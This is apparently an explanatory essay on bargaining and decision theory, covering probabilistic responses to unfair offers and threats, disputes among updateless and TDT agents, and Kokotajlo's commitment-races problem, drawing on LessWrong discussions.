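The penalty is deliberately small. The children in the novel learn that they are not retaliating when they reject an offer, because a 7:5 offer may be an honest mistake or reflect a different idea of fairness. In a later lesson, two children earn the units together but one has to work much harder, so they can reasonably disagree about whether 6:6 is fair. A responder who follows the rule gets 4.3 units on average from someone who sincerely believes 7:5 is fair. She would get nothing from him if she rejected all unfair offers.

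One objection to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post about the rule, was that the rule gives a proposer no better reason to be fair than a fixed threshold does. This is true, and the threshold gives him a stronger reason. If the responder rejects everything below 6, a proposer who offers a 7:5 split loses 6 units, whereas under the rule he loses a tiny fraction of a unit on average. The rule is better only when proposers make unfair offers anyway.

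This policy is also very lenient towards carelessness. A proposer who offers 8:4 by mistake loses almost nothing on average, while the responder loses 3 units compared with a fair offer. Like Tom with his bomb, he has little reason to write himself a reminder. A small misjudgment can also make an unfair offer seem worthwhile to him. If he believes she accepts 7:5 offers 90% of the time, he expects 6.3 units. She can guard against this by accepting such offers only 80% of the time. He would then have to overestimate her acceptance rate by about six percentage points to think the offer worthwhile, and she would still average 4 units if he offered 7:5 by honest mistake.

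People reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's formula does. In figures he reproduces, responders accepted an offer of $4 out of $10 in 79% of cases, close to the formula's 83%. But they accepted $3 only 45% of the time and $1 only 20% of the time, so a proposer who offered $1 averaged $1.80. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness may make sense when some responders are "doves" who readily accept low offers. Suppose most people accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which leaves the proposer with $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove who accepts $3 90% of the time, and the proposer can't tell who the doves are, he does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

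### The idea's origin in 2013

Yudkowsky first described the principle in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each program gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

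Suppose the first program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the second cooperates in all four. The first would get 14 and the second 9. That is 1 more than the second would get from constant defection, but if it accepted, everyone who read its code would offer it this bargain instead of 12 each. Yudkowsky thinks the second program should refuse.

The demanding program might sincerely believe that 13 for itself and 11 for the other program is fair. Yudkowsky's new idea was that the other program could settle for a bargain that is worse for both, such as 11 for the demanding program and 10 for the other. Both would get more than 8, but the demanding program would get less than the 12 it would get from an equal split, so it would gain nothing from its view of fairness. The informal principle is that an agent can accept an unfair bargain as long as both sides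 do worse than they would under a fair one.

In 2013 he imagined each side working down a list of worse and worse bargains until the two lists met. Accepting the demand at random has the same effect when there is no intermediate bargain to agree on. If a program accepts the 13:11 bargain just under 80% of the time and otherwise defects throughout, the demanding program averages just under 12 and the accepting program about 10.4.

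Both methods waste something, and Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method in the comments. Each side would receive the share that the other side considers fair for it. If two people each think they deserve 6 units out of 10, each gets 4, and 2 go to waste. Neither can gain by claiming more, because each person's claim affects only what the other gets.

A commenter objected that this also means nobody loses anything by making an outrageous claim. Someone who is slightly spiteful, or who breaks ties against other people, would claim everything, and could also threaten to do so without losing anything. Yudkowsky's small penalty removes the temptation. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had already proved that a bargaining method that wastes nothing will give people a reason to lie about what they value, so some waste is hard to avoid.

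### Paying a threatener some of the time

In 2024, Mikhail Samin extended the rule on LessWrong from unfair offers to threats. The target works out what a fair outcome would be and tries to agree on it. If the threatener insists on something else, the target gives in with a probability that leaves the threatener slightly worse off, on average, than the fair outcome would have.

Samin's example is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither does, each loses 100. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2. Suppose one driver commits to driving straight instead. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85, less than the 2 he would have averaged by agreeing to the coin toss. The other driver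 loses about 4 on average, which is far better than the certain loss of 100 from never giving in.

One formula covers these cases. Let *F* be what the person making the demand would get from a fair outcome, *g* what he gets if the target gives in, and *r* what he gets if she refuses. She can give in with any probability

*p* < (*F* − *r*) / (*g* − *r*).

In the ultimatum game, *r* is 0, so the limit for a 7:5 offer is 6/7. For a threat, the fair outcome is usually no threat, so *F* is 0. Since *r* is then the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, the limit equals his break-even probability.

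The Baron stands to gain 10 or lose 100, so the Countess can pay him up to 10/11 of the time, or about 91%, without making his threat profitable. If she pays 90% of the time, he expects to gain 9 from payment and lose 10 from refusal, a net loss of 1. If his threat is a mistake, she expects to lose 9 from paying and 10 from refusing, or 19 in total, compared with 100 if she always refuses.

If Barons threaten her by mistake 5% of the time, her average loss is about 1 if she pays 90% of the time and 5 if she always refuses. Paying 90% of the time remains better than always paying until about 53% of Barons threaten her despite her policy, compared with 10% for always refusing.

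These figures assume that the Baron knows how often she pays. If he thinks she pays 92% of the time when she really pays 90%, he will expect a threat to gain him 1.2, so he will make one. Paying less often protects her against such errors, but she loses more when a threat comes anyway.

| How often the Countess pays | Her average loss from a mistaken threat | How far the Baron must overestimate her payment rate before he threatens |
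|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 91 percentage points |
| 50% | 55 | 41 points |
| 80% | 28 | 11 points |
| 90% | 19 | 1 point |

Unless the Baron can read her policy directly, 90% is probably too high. He would need to see hundreds of her past answers to tell 90% from 92%, and blackmail victims don't publish their answers. He also has to believe that she leaves the decision to chance. Once threatened, she would rather pay than risk ruin on a die roll, so a CDT Countess would skip the roll if nobody was watching. An updateless Countess would roll and follow the result, even if it meant refusing.

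*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a mild version of this problem at a financial technology company. Before a performance review, an employee told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible outcome: 100% after the best rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a poor one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, because the employee didn't want to give early notice if it went badly. The employee had offered a way to make the random choice verifiable, but nobody thought it necessary. A commenter warned that in a workplace less used to thinking about risk, the scheme would look like a nasty game and permanently damage trust.

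The Countess's leniency also protects others less than strict refusal does. Among the 1,010 people whose letters the Baron holds, 92 who always refuse are enough to deter him, but it takes 919 who each refuse one time in ten. A small group of lenient updateless targets among payers therefore can't deter him this way, though its members lose less from trying.

The rule allows almost no leniency when the threatener would lose little by carrying out the threat. The stranger loses only 0.1 by disclosing the letters, so the Countess can pay him at most about 1% of the time. If she pays him 0.9% of the time and his threat is an innocent mistake, she loses about 99 on average, almost the same as if she always refused.

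### When both sides think they deserve more

Suppose two people have 10 units to divide, and each sincerely thinks their own fair share is 6. The proposer offers to keep 6 and give the responder 4. The responder thinks the proposer's fair share is 4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6. They get nothing about a third of the time, so the proposer averages about 4 units and the responder about 2.7.

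| What each thinks he or she deserves out of 10 | Chance that they make a deal | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 96% | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 43% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 11% | 1 | 0.1 |

Small disagreements waste little of what there is to divide, which is the main advantage of this approach over refusing every unfair offer. Large disagreements waste most of it, even though both sides are honest and neither is trying to exploit the other.

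The proposer can reduce the loss. When each side wants 6, he averages just under 4 by offering her 4, and would get exactly 4 by offering her 6. A CDT proposer who knows her rule therefore offers 6. An updateless proposer considers that responders would then gain by inflating their claims, so he applies the same rule to her. He thinks she deserves 4, so he can sometimes give her the 6 she wants, as long as she averages less than 4.

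If he offers her 6 units just under 40% of the time and 4 units otherwise, they each average just under 4. They now lose a fifth of the value instead of a third. Each gets almost what Armstrong's method would have given them, but he has to know both her idea of fairness and how she responds to unfair offers.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer for a proposer facing a responder who demands $9 out of $10. The proposer might offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. If the responder rejects the $1 offers, she averages $4.50, which is less than the $5 she could have had by asking for a fair share.

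People who keep losing deals in this way may adjust their ideas of fairness, and the children in the novel do gradually converge. But a participant in the discussion of Samin's post worried that anyone who lowers her claim after repeated rejections becomes exploitable again, because others could reject her offers to teach her to expect less. Samin replied that children may reasonably learn from one another how much effort a task takes, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably should not adjust. Refusing to adjust protects the adult from exploitation, but two sides that never adjust will keep losing a third of the value in every deal.

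### Offers that come one after another

Suppose the proposer can make another offer after a rejection, and the responder treats each offer as if it were the only one. With 12 units to divide, he opens with 11:1 in his favor, which she accepts a little under 6/11 of the time. If she refuses, he offers 10:2, then 9:3, and so on until she accepts, which she always does by 6:6. On average, he gets about 10.3 units and she gets 1.7.

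She can't solve this by rejecting all further unfair offers once she has rejected one. He can still open with 11:1 and go straight to 6:6 if she refuses. He then averages about 8.7 units, because he can still get 6 after the first rejection.

The formula's limit of 6/11 assumes that he gets nothing after a rejection, so *r* is 0. If he can fall back on a fair deal, *r* equals *F* and the limit is 0, so she should reject every unfair opening offer. Samin in effect advises a responder facing someone who improves his offers after a rejection to turn down the first one, explain her policy and accept at random only when no more offers can follow. She might also haggle until he stops improving his offer and treat the last one as final.

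*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* points out that the same problem arises if the proposer can deal with somebody else. If a buyer gets only half the paperclips he wanted at an unfairly low price, he loses nothing if he can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. Suppose that after a rejection the proposer has an even chance of getting 6 units elsewhere, and that his fair share here is still 6. Then *r* is 3, and the responder should accept a 9:3 offer less than half the time instead of two-thirds of the time.

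Rejecting first offers also has a drawback, because someone may come back with a better offer for an honest reason, perhaps because he tried other buyers and did worse than he expected. The participant who raised the problem could not see how to reopen negotiations in such cases without encouraging people to invent reasons. Reopening is safe if the new information is something the other side can't fake, such as a fall in a published price, but much of what people learn between offers is private.

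### Unknown payoffs and natural hazards

To calculate how often she can pay, the Countess must know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises her to refuse outright if she knows nothing about his payoffs, and otherwise to pay rarely enough that she is sure it doesn't encourage him.

This may be too cautious. Suppose she can't tell Barons from strangers. If she pays 90% of the time, she deters the Barons but not the strangers. If she pays less than 1% of the time, she deters both, but she loses about 99 on each mistaken threat. Suppose also that 5% of the threateners she could deter threaten her anyway by mistake. Then paying 90% of the time is better as long as fewer than about 22% of potential threateners are strangers. But that share will rise if her leniency attracts more strangers.

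The stranger can also deceive her by exaggerating how much he would lose by carrying out his threat, since the rule allows her to pay more often when that loss is larger. If he convinces her that he would lose 100 units by disclosing, she will pay him 90% of the time, and he will make about 9 units per threat. In Ellsberg's analysis, a threatener has to convince his victim that he would carry out the threat, but here he also gains by convincing her that doing so would hurt him badly.

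Samin argued that one should treat a stone with "threat" written on it like any other threatener, since people who ignore where threats come from will have fewer stones thrown at them. A critic asked about a boulder rolling towards a driver, who should obviously swerve every time. Samin agreed that the driver should swerve, because nobody sent the boulder and swerving does not cause more boulders to roll. Yudkowsky similarly says that a farmer should not reject a field's harvest because it gives him an "unfair" amount of grain. But if someone built a robot that rejects every offer below $9 out of $10, he says a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, because otherwise anyone could profit by turning himself into such a robot.

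But as the critic pointed out, this gives agents an incentive to look like boulders. They can also send somebody with no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they give customer service staff a script and no power to change it. Another participant argued that whoever sends the messenger still collects the benefit, so the target should respond to the sender. This is right if she can identify the sender, but otherwise she faces the same problem as the target of the sadistic AI.

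Giving in with some probability, instead of always refusing, at least reduces the average loss from this kind of mistake. Suppose a driver loses 10 by swerving to avoid a boulder and 100 if it hits her. If she mistakes it for the Baron's kind of threat and swerves 90% of the time, she loses 19 on average, compared with 10 if she always swerved and 100 if she always refused.

A proposer might also claim to be like the boulder. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined one who says he fixed his offer before he knew whom he would face. The responder can no longer change that offer. But if he chose it because he expected responders in general to take what they can get, her policy is part of what he was predicting, and she should still roll her dice to decide whether to accept. If he would have made the same offer whatever he expected responders to do, rejecting it achieves nothing.

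### Where the fair share comes from

The rule specifies how to respond to an unfair demand, but not which demands are unfair. Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member adds. He also says nobody has derived the rule from a decision theory. *Cooperative Oracles*, which generalizes the 2013 principle to games with any number of players, also starts by assuming that each player has a set of outcomes the player considers fair.

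The updateless rule doesn't supply the missing part. A responder whose prior is that she will meet only CDT proposers should demand $9 out of $10, and one whose prior is that she will meet only people committed to keeping $9 should accept $1. She has reason to ask for $5 if she expects to meet people who treat $5 as fair, because anyone following Yudkowsky's rule will make sure she gains nothing by asking for more, and they have the same reason to ask her for $5. But this reasoning would support $7 for proposers and $3 for responders equally well if everyone already thought that split was fair.

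Without an independent account of fairness, it is also hard to say who is threatening whom. A LessWrong user pointed out in 2026 that a responder who vows to reject anything under $5 is planning to harm both sides to change what the proposer does. If he should never give in to threats, perhaps he should ignore her and offer $1. Some replies argued that her vow is a threat if she demands $9, but only defends her fair share if she demands $5. Most people would probably agree, but then even the advice to refuse threats depends on knowing what each side deserves. If the proposer honestly thinks that her fair share is $4, her vow to reject anything under $5 will look to him like a threat.

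## When both sides are updateless and each expects the other to yield

Agent A has a cookie worth 1 unit. Agent B has drafted a letter threatening to destroy the universe unless A hands over the cookie. B decides whether to send the letter, and then A decides whether to hand over the cookie.

| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B sends nothing, and A keeps the cookie | 1 | 0 |
| B sends the letter, and A hands over the cookie | 0 | 1 |
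| B sends the letter, and A keeps the cookie | −∞ | −∞ |

*Do Timeless Decision Theorists reject all blackmail from other Timeless Decision Theorists?*, a question posted on LessWrong, uses this game to argue that they do not. A might reason that if it always refuses, B will see that the letter is useless and won't send it. But B might reason that if it always sends the letter, A will see that refusing is useless and will hand over the cookie. If each acts on its own reasoning, B sends the letter, A keeps the cookie, and the universe ends.

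To show that TDT can't recommend this, the questioner compares two programs for A, one that hands over the cookie when the letter arrives and one that keeps it regardless. B responds to whichever program A has. Running the resolute program is also a kind of blackmail, because B must then either go without the cookie or destroy everything. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, with A and B swapped. Two agents who apply the same theory to the same problem must reach the same answer, so if TDT recommends that A be resolute, it also recommends that B send the letter. That outcome is much worse for A than giving up a cookie, so TDT can't recommend being resolute. The questioner adds that this doesn't prove TDT agents give in as CDT agents do, since some other program might do better than both.

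One participant replied that the argument needs exact symmetry. A TDT agent can treat its opponent's choice as its own only if the two choices are outputs of the same computation. If the players' positions differ even slightly, they need not choose alike. The participant also thought that TDT was undefined in games like this, because TDT selects the program with the highest payoff, but A's payoff also depends on B's program. If A chooses first and B responds, A refuses resolutely and keeps the cookie, but if B chooses first, B sends the letter and gets the cookie. TDT doesn't specify which order is right.

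The questioner's argument has another gap. The two games match only if we ignore which agent has the cookie and which has the letter. An agent that can tell the difference might follow the rule "never send, never hand over". Two agents with this rule never harm each other, and whoever has the cookie keeps it. The rule "always send, always hand over" is just as safe, except that the cookie changes hands every time. An agent that is equally likely to be in either position averages half a cookie under both rules. So the argument rules out being resolute in both positions, but it doesn't show in which position an agent should give way. If A follows "never send, never hand over" and B follows "always send, always hand over", the universe still ends when A has the cookie and B has the letter.

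### The superior vantage

*The Blackmail Equation* avoids this problem by giving one side an advantage. The table shows the Baron's four tactics and the Countess's response to each.

| The Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | What she does | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | He discloses | He stays silent | Refuses | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | He discloses | He discloses | Refuses | −100, −100 |
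| Not-a-word | He stays silent | He stays silent | Refuses | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | He stays silent | He discloses | Pays | 10, −10 |

The Baron has to predict the Countess, who has to predict the Baron, and this could go on forever. He stops the regress by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that she already knows he has adopted it. That assumption is true in the post's formal version, because her program runs his until it finds his tactic, treats that tactic as fixed, and picks the better of her two options.

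Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage, which the predictor in Newcomb's problem also has. The predictor fills box B based on what the chooser will do, but the chooser can't adopt a rule that depends on which rule the predictor uses.

The Baron and the Countess can't both have this advantage over each other. The Baron has it only if the Countess takes his tactic as fixed. She can't do that and also compare her policies by how he would respond to each, as she must to have the advantage herself.

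But they can both believe they have it. The Baron imagines a Countess who takes his tactic as given, and concludes that she will pay. The Countess imagines a Baron who takes her policy as given, and concludes that he will leave her alone. Each conclusion would be correct if the real opponent were like the imagined one, but neither is. He threatens, she refuses, he discloses, and both lose 100.

Neither has to be certain for this to happen. Suppose each is 95% sure that the other will give way. The Baron expects to gain 9.5 from payment and lose 5 from refusal, so a resolute threat looks 4.5 units better to him than silence. The Countess expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by paying, so refusal looks 5 units better to her. Both have calculated correctly from their priors, but those priors can't both describe well a world where everyone calculates this way.

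If the Countess discovers the Baron's mistake in time, she can avoid disclosure by paying him. But then his belief that she would give way becomes correct, and he gains 10 units by having held it stubbornly.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky objected that the Countess isn't doomed to pay. He was claiming only that the Baron wins *if* he has the vantage. He argued that she could decide not to pay whatever the Baron did, and that if the Baron's program then ran forever, that would not be her problem. He thought the most likely solution was to respond to offers and not to threats. The reply was that nobody had an algorithm that reliably did this, so by that standard every agent anyone could design was defective.

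Even the roles of threatener and target are less clear here than they seem. Disclosure would hurt the Baron as much as the Countess, so she can threaten him with it too. Another commenter pointed out that after paying him, she could use the same secret to get her money back. He could then demand it again, and so on. If they both foresee this, it isn't obvious why she should be the one to pay first.

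### Who moves first?

Wei Dai and Yudkowsky had discussed the same problem in 2009, when both were still working out their theories. Dai described a game with three players, two of which are AIs that use TDT and can't modify themselves. Someone else designs the third player, and the two AIs see the design. Then two of the three players, chosen at random, play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

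Suppose the designer submits a CDT player, which always defects. Each TDT player has an even chance of facing it. The TDT players average 2.5 if they cooperate and get 1 if they defect, so they cooperate, and the CDT player gets 6. A TDT player in its place would have got only 5. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners".

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the TDT players instead defected whenever the designer submitted a CDT player. The designer would then get 1 for submitting a CDT player and 5 for submitting a TDT player. But this plan is itself a threat, because the TDT players are prepared to take 1 instead of 2.5 to influence the designer. The designer may submit a CDT player anyway, expecting them to relent.

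Whether the plan works depends on who adjusts to whom, and the order in which the agents act in time doesn't settle that. Dai proposed a *logical* order of moves, based on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B moves first. A has to take B's choice as given, so B can treat A's choice as a response to its own.

Yudkowsky found this hard to accept, because it would often make moving second a disadvantage. In Chicken, for instance, a driver who always responds to the other's move will swerve if the other throws the steering wheel out of the window. He thought a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, since it could always act as if it had less. If both drivers want to move first, that suggests neither will, so the solution can't depend on a fixed order of moves. Perhaps both should choose at random with certain odds, as players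 do in some games with simultaneous moves, but he hadn't worked this out.

Dai doubted that a TDT agent could simply decide to use less computing power. Its opponents might reason the same way and make the same decision, or they might distrust an agent they couldn't simulate. An agent known to lack computing power would have the advantage without trying. Yudkowsky replied that the simple games they were discussing required very little computing power, and that an agent with too little to simulate its opponent couldn't use TDT at all.

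Moving second can be an advantage. Other participants pointed out that a general benefits from knowing the enemy's plans, and that a buyer who is unsure of the market price may want the seller to name one first. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can predict the other always wins. In these cases the predictor gains because the other side would rather keep its choice hidden. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel wants the other driver to know.

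Yudkowsky also compared the CDT player to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. If nobody wrote the word for a purpose, the cardboard does move first, because it responds to nothing. But Dai's designer submits the player *because* of how the TDT players will respond, so the designer's choice may not come before theirs. Another participant added that anyone who meets what looks like a simple CDT player should suspect that somebody made it look that way. The trick works less well as more agents try it, so only a limited number of them can benefit from seeming to move first.

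Yudkowsky admitted that his theory didn't settle the logical order of moves, and he thought this was the central problem. The discussion therefore left open whether an agent committed to refusing threats comes logically before one committed to making them.

### The player who predicts best gets $1

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game, credited to Vladimir Slepnev, in which predicting well leads to a bad result. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

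The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't understand UDT, but remembers hearing that UDT agents predict very well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. So he writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

| | The other player writes 1 | The other player writes 5 | The other player writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
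| You write 1 | You get 1, they get 1 | You get 1, they get 5 | You get 1, they get 9 |
| You write 5 | You get 5, they get 1 | You get 5, they get 5 | Both get 0 |
| You write 9 | You get 9, they get 1 | Both get 0 | Both get 0 |

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that the agent loses because it is better at predicting. UDT does well in another example from their paper. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he predicts that the agent will pay.

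The paper's version of UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that it can prove leads to each one. Here the best outcome is losing nothing. The agent can prove that refusing leads to this outcome because the researcher would foresee the refusal, so it refuses.

Now suppose that the researcher will release the virus whatever he predicts the agent will do. The agent then loses money under every policy. The smallest possible loss is $100 million, and the agent can prove that paying leads to it, so it pays. The agent therefore refuses to pay only when the researcher's decision depends on its policy. A researcher who knew this would have a good reason to release the virus regardless of his prediction.

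In the game with numbers, the agent treats the human's 9 like the second researcher's virus. Once it has simulated him, it knows that he writes 9, and nothing it writes can change that. But he wrote 9 because of what he had heard about agents like this one. If they were known for answering 9 with 5, he would probably have written 5 himself. The agent ignores what it sees when it chooses a policy, but it still uses what it has worked out about the other player, and those conclusions can be used against it much as observations could be.

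Dai noticed a related problem in 2009. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to work out the first one's move exactly. Once it knows that move, its own choice seems to provide no further evidence about what the first agent does, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. If the second agent had been unable to complete the calculation, they might both have cooperated.

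The human in the demand game also takes a risk, because the rumour he heard may be false. Suppose he could get $5 for certain by writing 5. If he writes 9 and the agent insists on $5, he gets nothing. He should therefore write 9 only if he thinks the chance that the agent will give way is more than 5/9, or about 56%. If two players have heard this rumour about each other, they may both write 9 and get nothing. If instead each wrongly expects the other to write 9, both write 1, and $8 goes unclaimed.

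In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin extended Yudkowsky's rule to threats. A commenter on the post replaced the human with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. An agent that takes the rock's number as given writes 1, so the rock gets $9. The commenter concluded that the rock is more rational than the agent in this game. Samin replied that the agent should apply the same rule and write 1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

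Against a real rock, Samin's rule only loses money. The agent averages about $0.55 instead of $1, and resisting doesn't change what the rock does. But some of the "rocks" may be people who write 9 only because they expect the agent to give way. Suppose there is one such person for every nine real rocks, and he would write 5 if the agent resisted. By always giving way, the agent gets $1 from each of them, or $10 in total. By following Samin's rule, it gets about $5 from the nine rocks and $5 from the person, which is also about $10. If more than one in ten are people like this, the rule earns more than always giving way.

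### Does anything favour the target?

Samin thinks smart agents probably won't threaten each other. An updateless driver would swerve for a natural boulder, but not for someone who had turned himself into a boulder because he expected drivers to swerve. It makes no difference whether that person was thinking of updateless drivers in particular. An agent can avoid any way of making decisions that encourages others to turn into boulders, so nobody gains by becoming one.

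A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, objected that this reasoning also works for the threatener. Each side wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, the target so that the threatener will respond by leaving her alone, and the threatener so that the target will respond by paying. If it makes sense for her to ignore boulders made to influence her, it may also make sense for him to ignore refusals adopted to influence him.

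DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the same objection to the view that a fair policy settles bargaining. That view assumes that the other side will look at the policy and choose its best response. But someone who adopts a fixed policy to avoid being exploited is not choosing a best response herself, and she can't be very confident that the other side won't do the same. A critic suggested that an agent would moderate its demands after seeing that its opponent would reject high ones. DiGiovanni answered that the opponent could just as well see the high demands and moderate its refusal.

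If two updateless agents both ignore what they could learn about each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to drive straight if, under its prior, the other is likely enough to swerve, and their priors may differ.

Being able to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help much either. There, two agents who can read each other's code both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each can agree to cooperate if the other does. In the cookie game, they agree only that the universe should survive. Each wants the cookie, and if either gets it, no other outcome would be better for both. DiGiovanni argues that people often treat this kind of disagreement as if a solution to problems like the prisoner's dilemma would remove it.

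The agents could avoid a crash if they used exactly the same procedure to decide who gives way. But two agents with the same decision theory may still use different procedures. They may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. They may also have learned from different opponents. If one has mostly met opponents who yield, it has reason to expect the other to yield too, even though the other may have mostly met fair bargainers and so have reason to insist on a fair deal.

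The payoffs often break the symmetry between the two sides, but not always in the target's favour. If every threatener would threaten a target who would yield, the two sides need the following levels of confidence before being resolute is worthwhile.

| | The threatener must be this sure that the target will yield | The target must be this sure that the threatener will yield |
|---|---|---|
| The Baron and the Countess | 91% | 90% |
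| The Baron, if disclosure would cost the Countess only 20 | 91% | 50% |
| The stranger and the Countess | 1% | 90% |

The Baron and the Countess are almost evenly matched. If the secret were less damaging to her, she could be resolute while being much less sure that he would back down. But the stranger loses so little by disclosing that he can be resolute with only a 1% chance that she will yield, while she still has to be 90% sure that he will back down. If they both know all this, the calculation favours him.

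The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk said that cooperation between targets might favour an outcome without threats, but that other considerations might favour threateners. Targets who refuse together can make threats unprofitable, as 92 people could when the Baron held 1,010 people's letters. But a threatener can look for isolated targets, or ones with a lot to lose.

The target's side also has an advantage among agents who might be in either position. In the cookie game, "never send, never hand over" and "always send, always hand over" are equally good for them as long as nothing goes wrong. But if the sender loses anything by sending a letter, or if even one recipient in a million refuses by mistake, the first policy is better.

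Another LessWrong participant thought that no abstract argument could favour either side, because the same argument with the roles swapped would prove the opposite. Two very advanced agents would recognize this and might compromise, with the threatener making half of its possible threats and the target always paying. The Baron would then gain 5 units on average and the Countess would lose 5. The participant disliked this conclusion but couldn't see how logic alone would rule it out.

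Samin's critics also asked whether anyone could derive his result mathematically from a decision theory. One of them recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem. The case for a world without threats therefore rests partly on the expectation that very intelligent agents would find a way to avoid such obvious waste. That is reasonable to expect of agents who know each other well, but each side can use the same reasoning to predict that the other will be sensible enough to give way.

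DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, which makes fair demands less risky. But agents can differ greatly in what they want and how much they fear conflict, and some may think an aggressive demand is worth the risk. Refusing every Baron is worthwhile for the Countess only while fewer than one in ten of them think so.

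## How one wrong belief spreads through commitments

Before making an aggressive demand, an agent has to guess how many others have already committed to making one. It also has to decide how long to keep guessing, because the others may be predicting what it will do in the meantime.

Suppose two agents play Chicken with these payoffs.

| | The other yields | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | You get 5, they get 5 | You get 2, they get 8 |
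| You commit | You get 8, they get 2 | Both get −10 |

Each agent can commit immediately, or wait to see whether the other has committed, and yield if it has. Let *k* be the probability that the other commits. Committing has an expected value of 8(1 − *k*) − 10*k*, or 8 − 18*k*. Waiting has an expected value of 5(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, or 5 − 3*k*. Committing therefore looks better whenever *k* is below 20%.

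If both agents put *k* at 10%, each expects 6.2 from committing and 4.7 from waiting. Both commit, and both get −10.

They would have avoided the crash if each had put *k* at 21%, because both would then have waited and got 5. Their belief would still have been wrong, since neither would have committed, but the mistake would have been harmless. At 19%, both would have committed and crashed. Agents who know each other's true odds of committing do fairly well, since they can reach an equilibrium in which each commits 20% of the time. They then crash once in 25 games and average 4.4 each.

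An agent may commit without looking first because it expects its opponent to take advantage of any delay. If the opponent didn't react to the delay, the agent could wait, yield if the other had committed, and otherwise commit and take the 8. This plan would be worth 8(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, which is better than committing at once unless *k* is 0. But an opponent that can tell the agent will look first and yield to a commitment has a strong reason to commit. An agent that predicts this expects only 2 from waiting, so committing at once looks better to it as long as fewer than a third of its possible opponents would commit regardless.

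### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this pressure among agents he calls consequentialists. They choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone deliberately removed the good ones. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each of them therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

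"Before" here refers to how much an agent has learned about the others when it commits, whether by watching them or by working out what they would do. This is close to the logical order of moves that Dai and Yudkowsky discussed. An agent can commit a century after its opponent and still be first in this sense, if it has learned nothing about the opponent by then.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. A driver who throws out the steering wheel makes one commitment, while an agent that becomes updateless settles how it will respond to every threat and offer it might receive, using whatever it believes at that moment. Suppose the Countess becomes updateless while she thinks that 5% of Barons are unresponsive, when the true figure is 20%. She commits to refusing, which loses her 20 per Baron on average, while paying would lose her 10. Over 50 Barons, she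 loses about 500 more than if she had paid. If she had committed separately for each Baron, she could have noticed her mistake after the first few.

She could avoid this by thinking longer before she becomes updateless, but in acausal bargaining the others may be working out her thoughts as she has them and responding to them. Kokotajlo infers that bluffing is impossible there and that the pressure to commit early is constant. Consequentialist agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing sooner.

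One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such a bad outcome and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are intelligent enough, at least in the ways that matter. Another objection is that people seldom fight ruinous wars over threats. He answers that people are bad at binding themselves, while an AI could do it by altering its own code, and that people do fight such wars when no authority can stop them. A third objection is that anyone who falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many similar arguments that it would never become dangerous. He hopes this is true but doesn't want to count on it.

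His own experience supports the worry about haste. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to actually commit himself.

### From a wrong belief to a war

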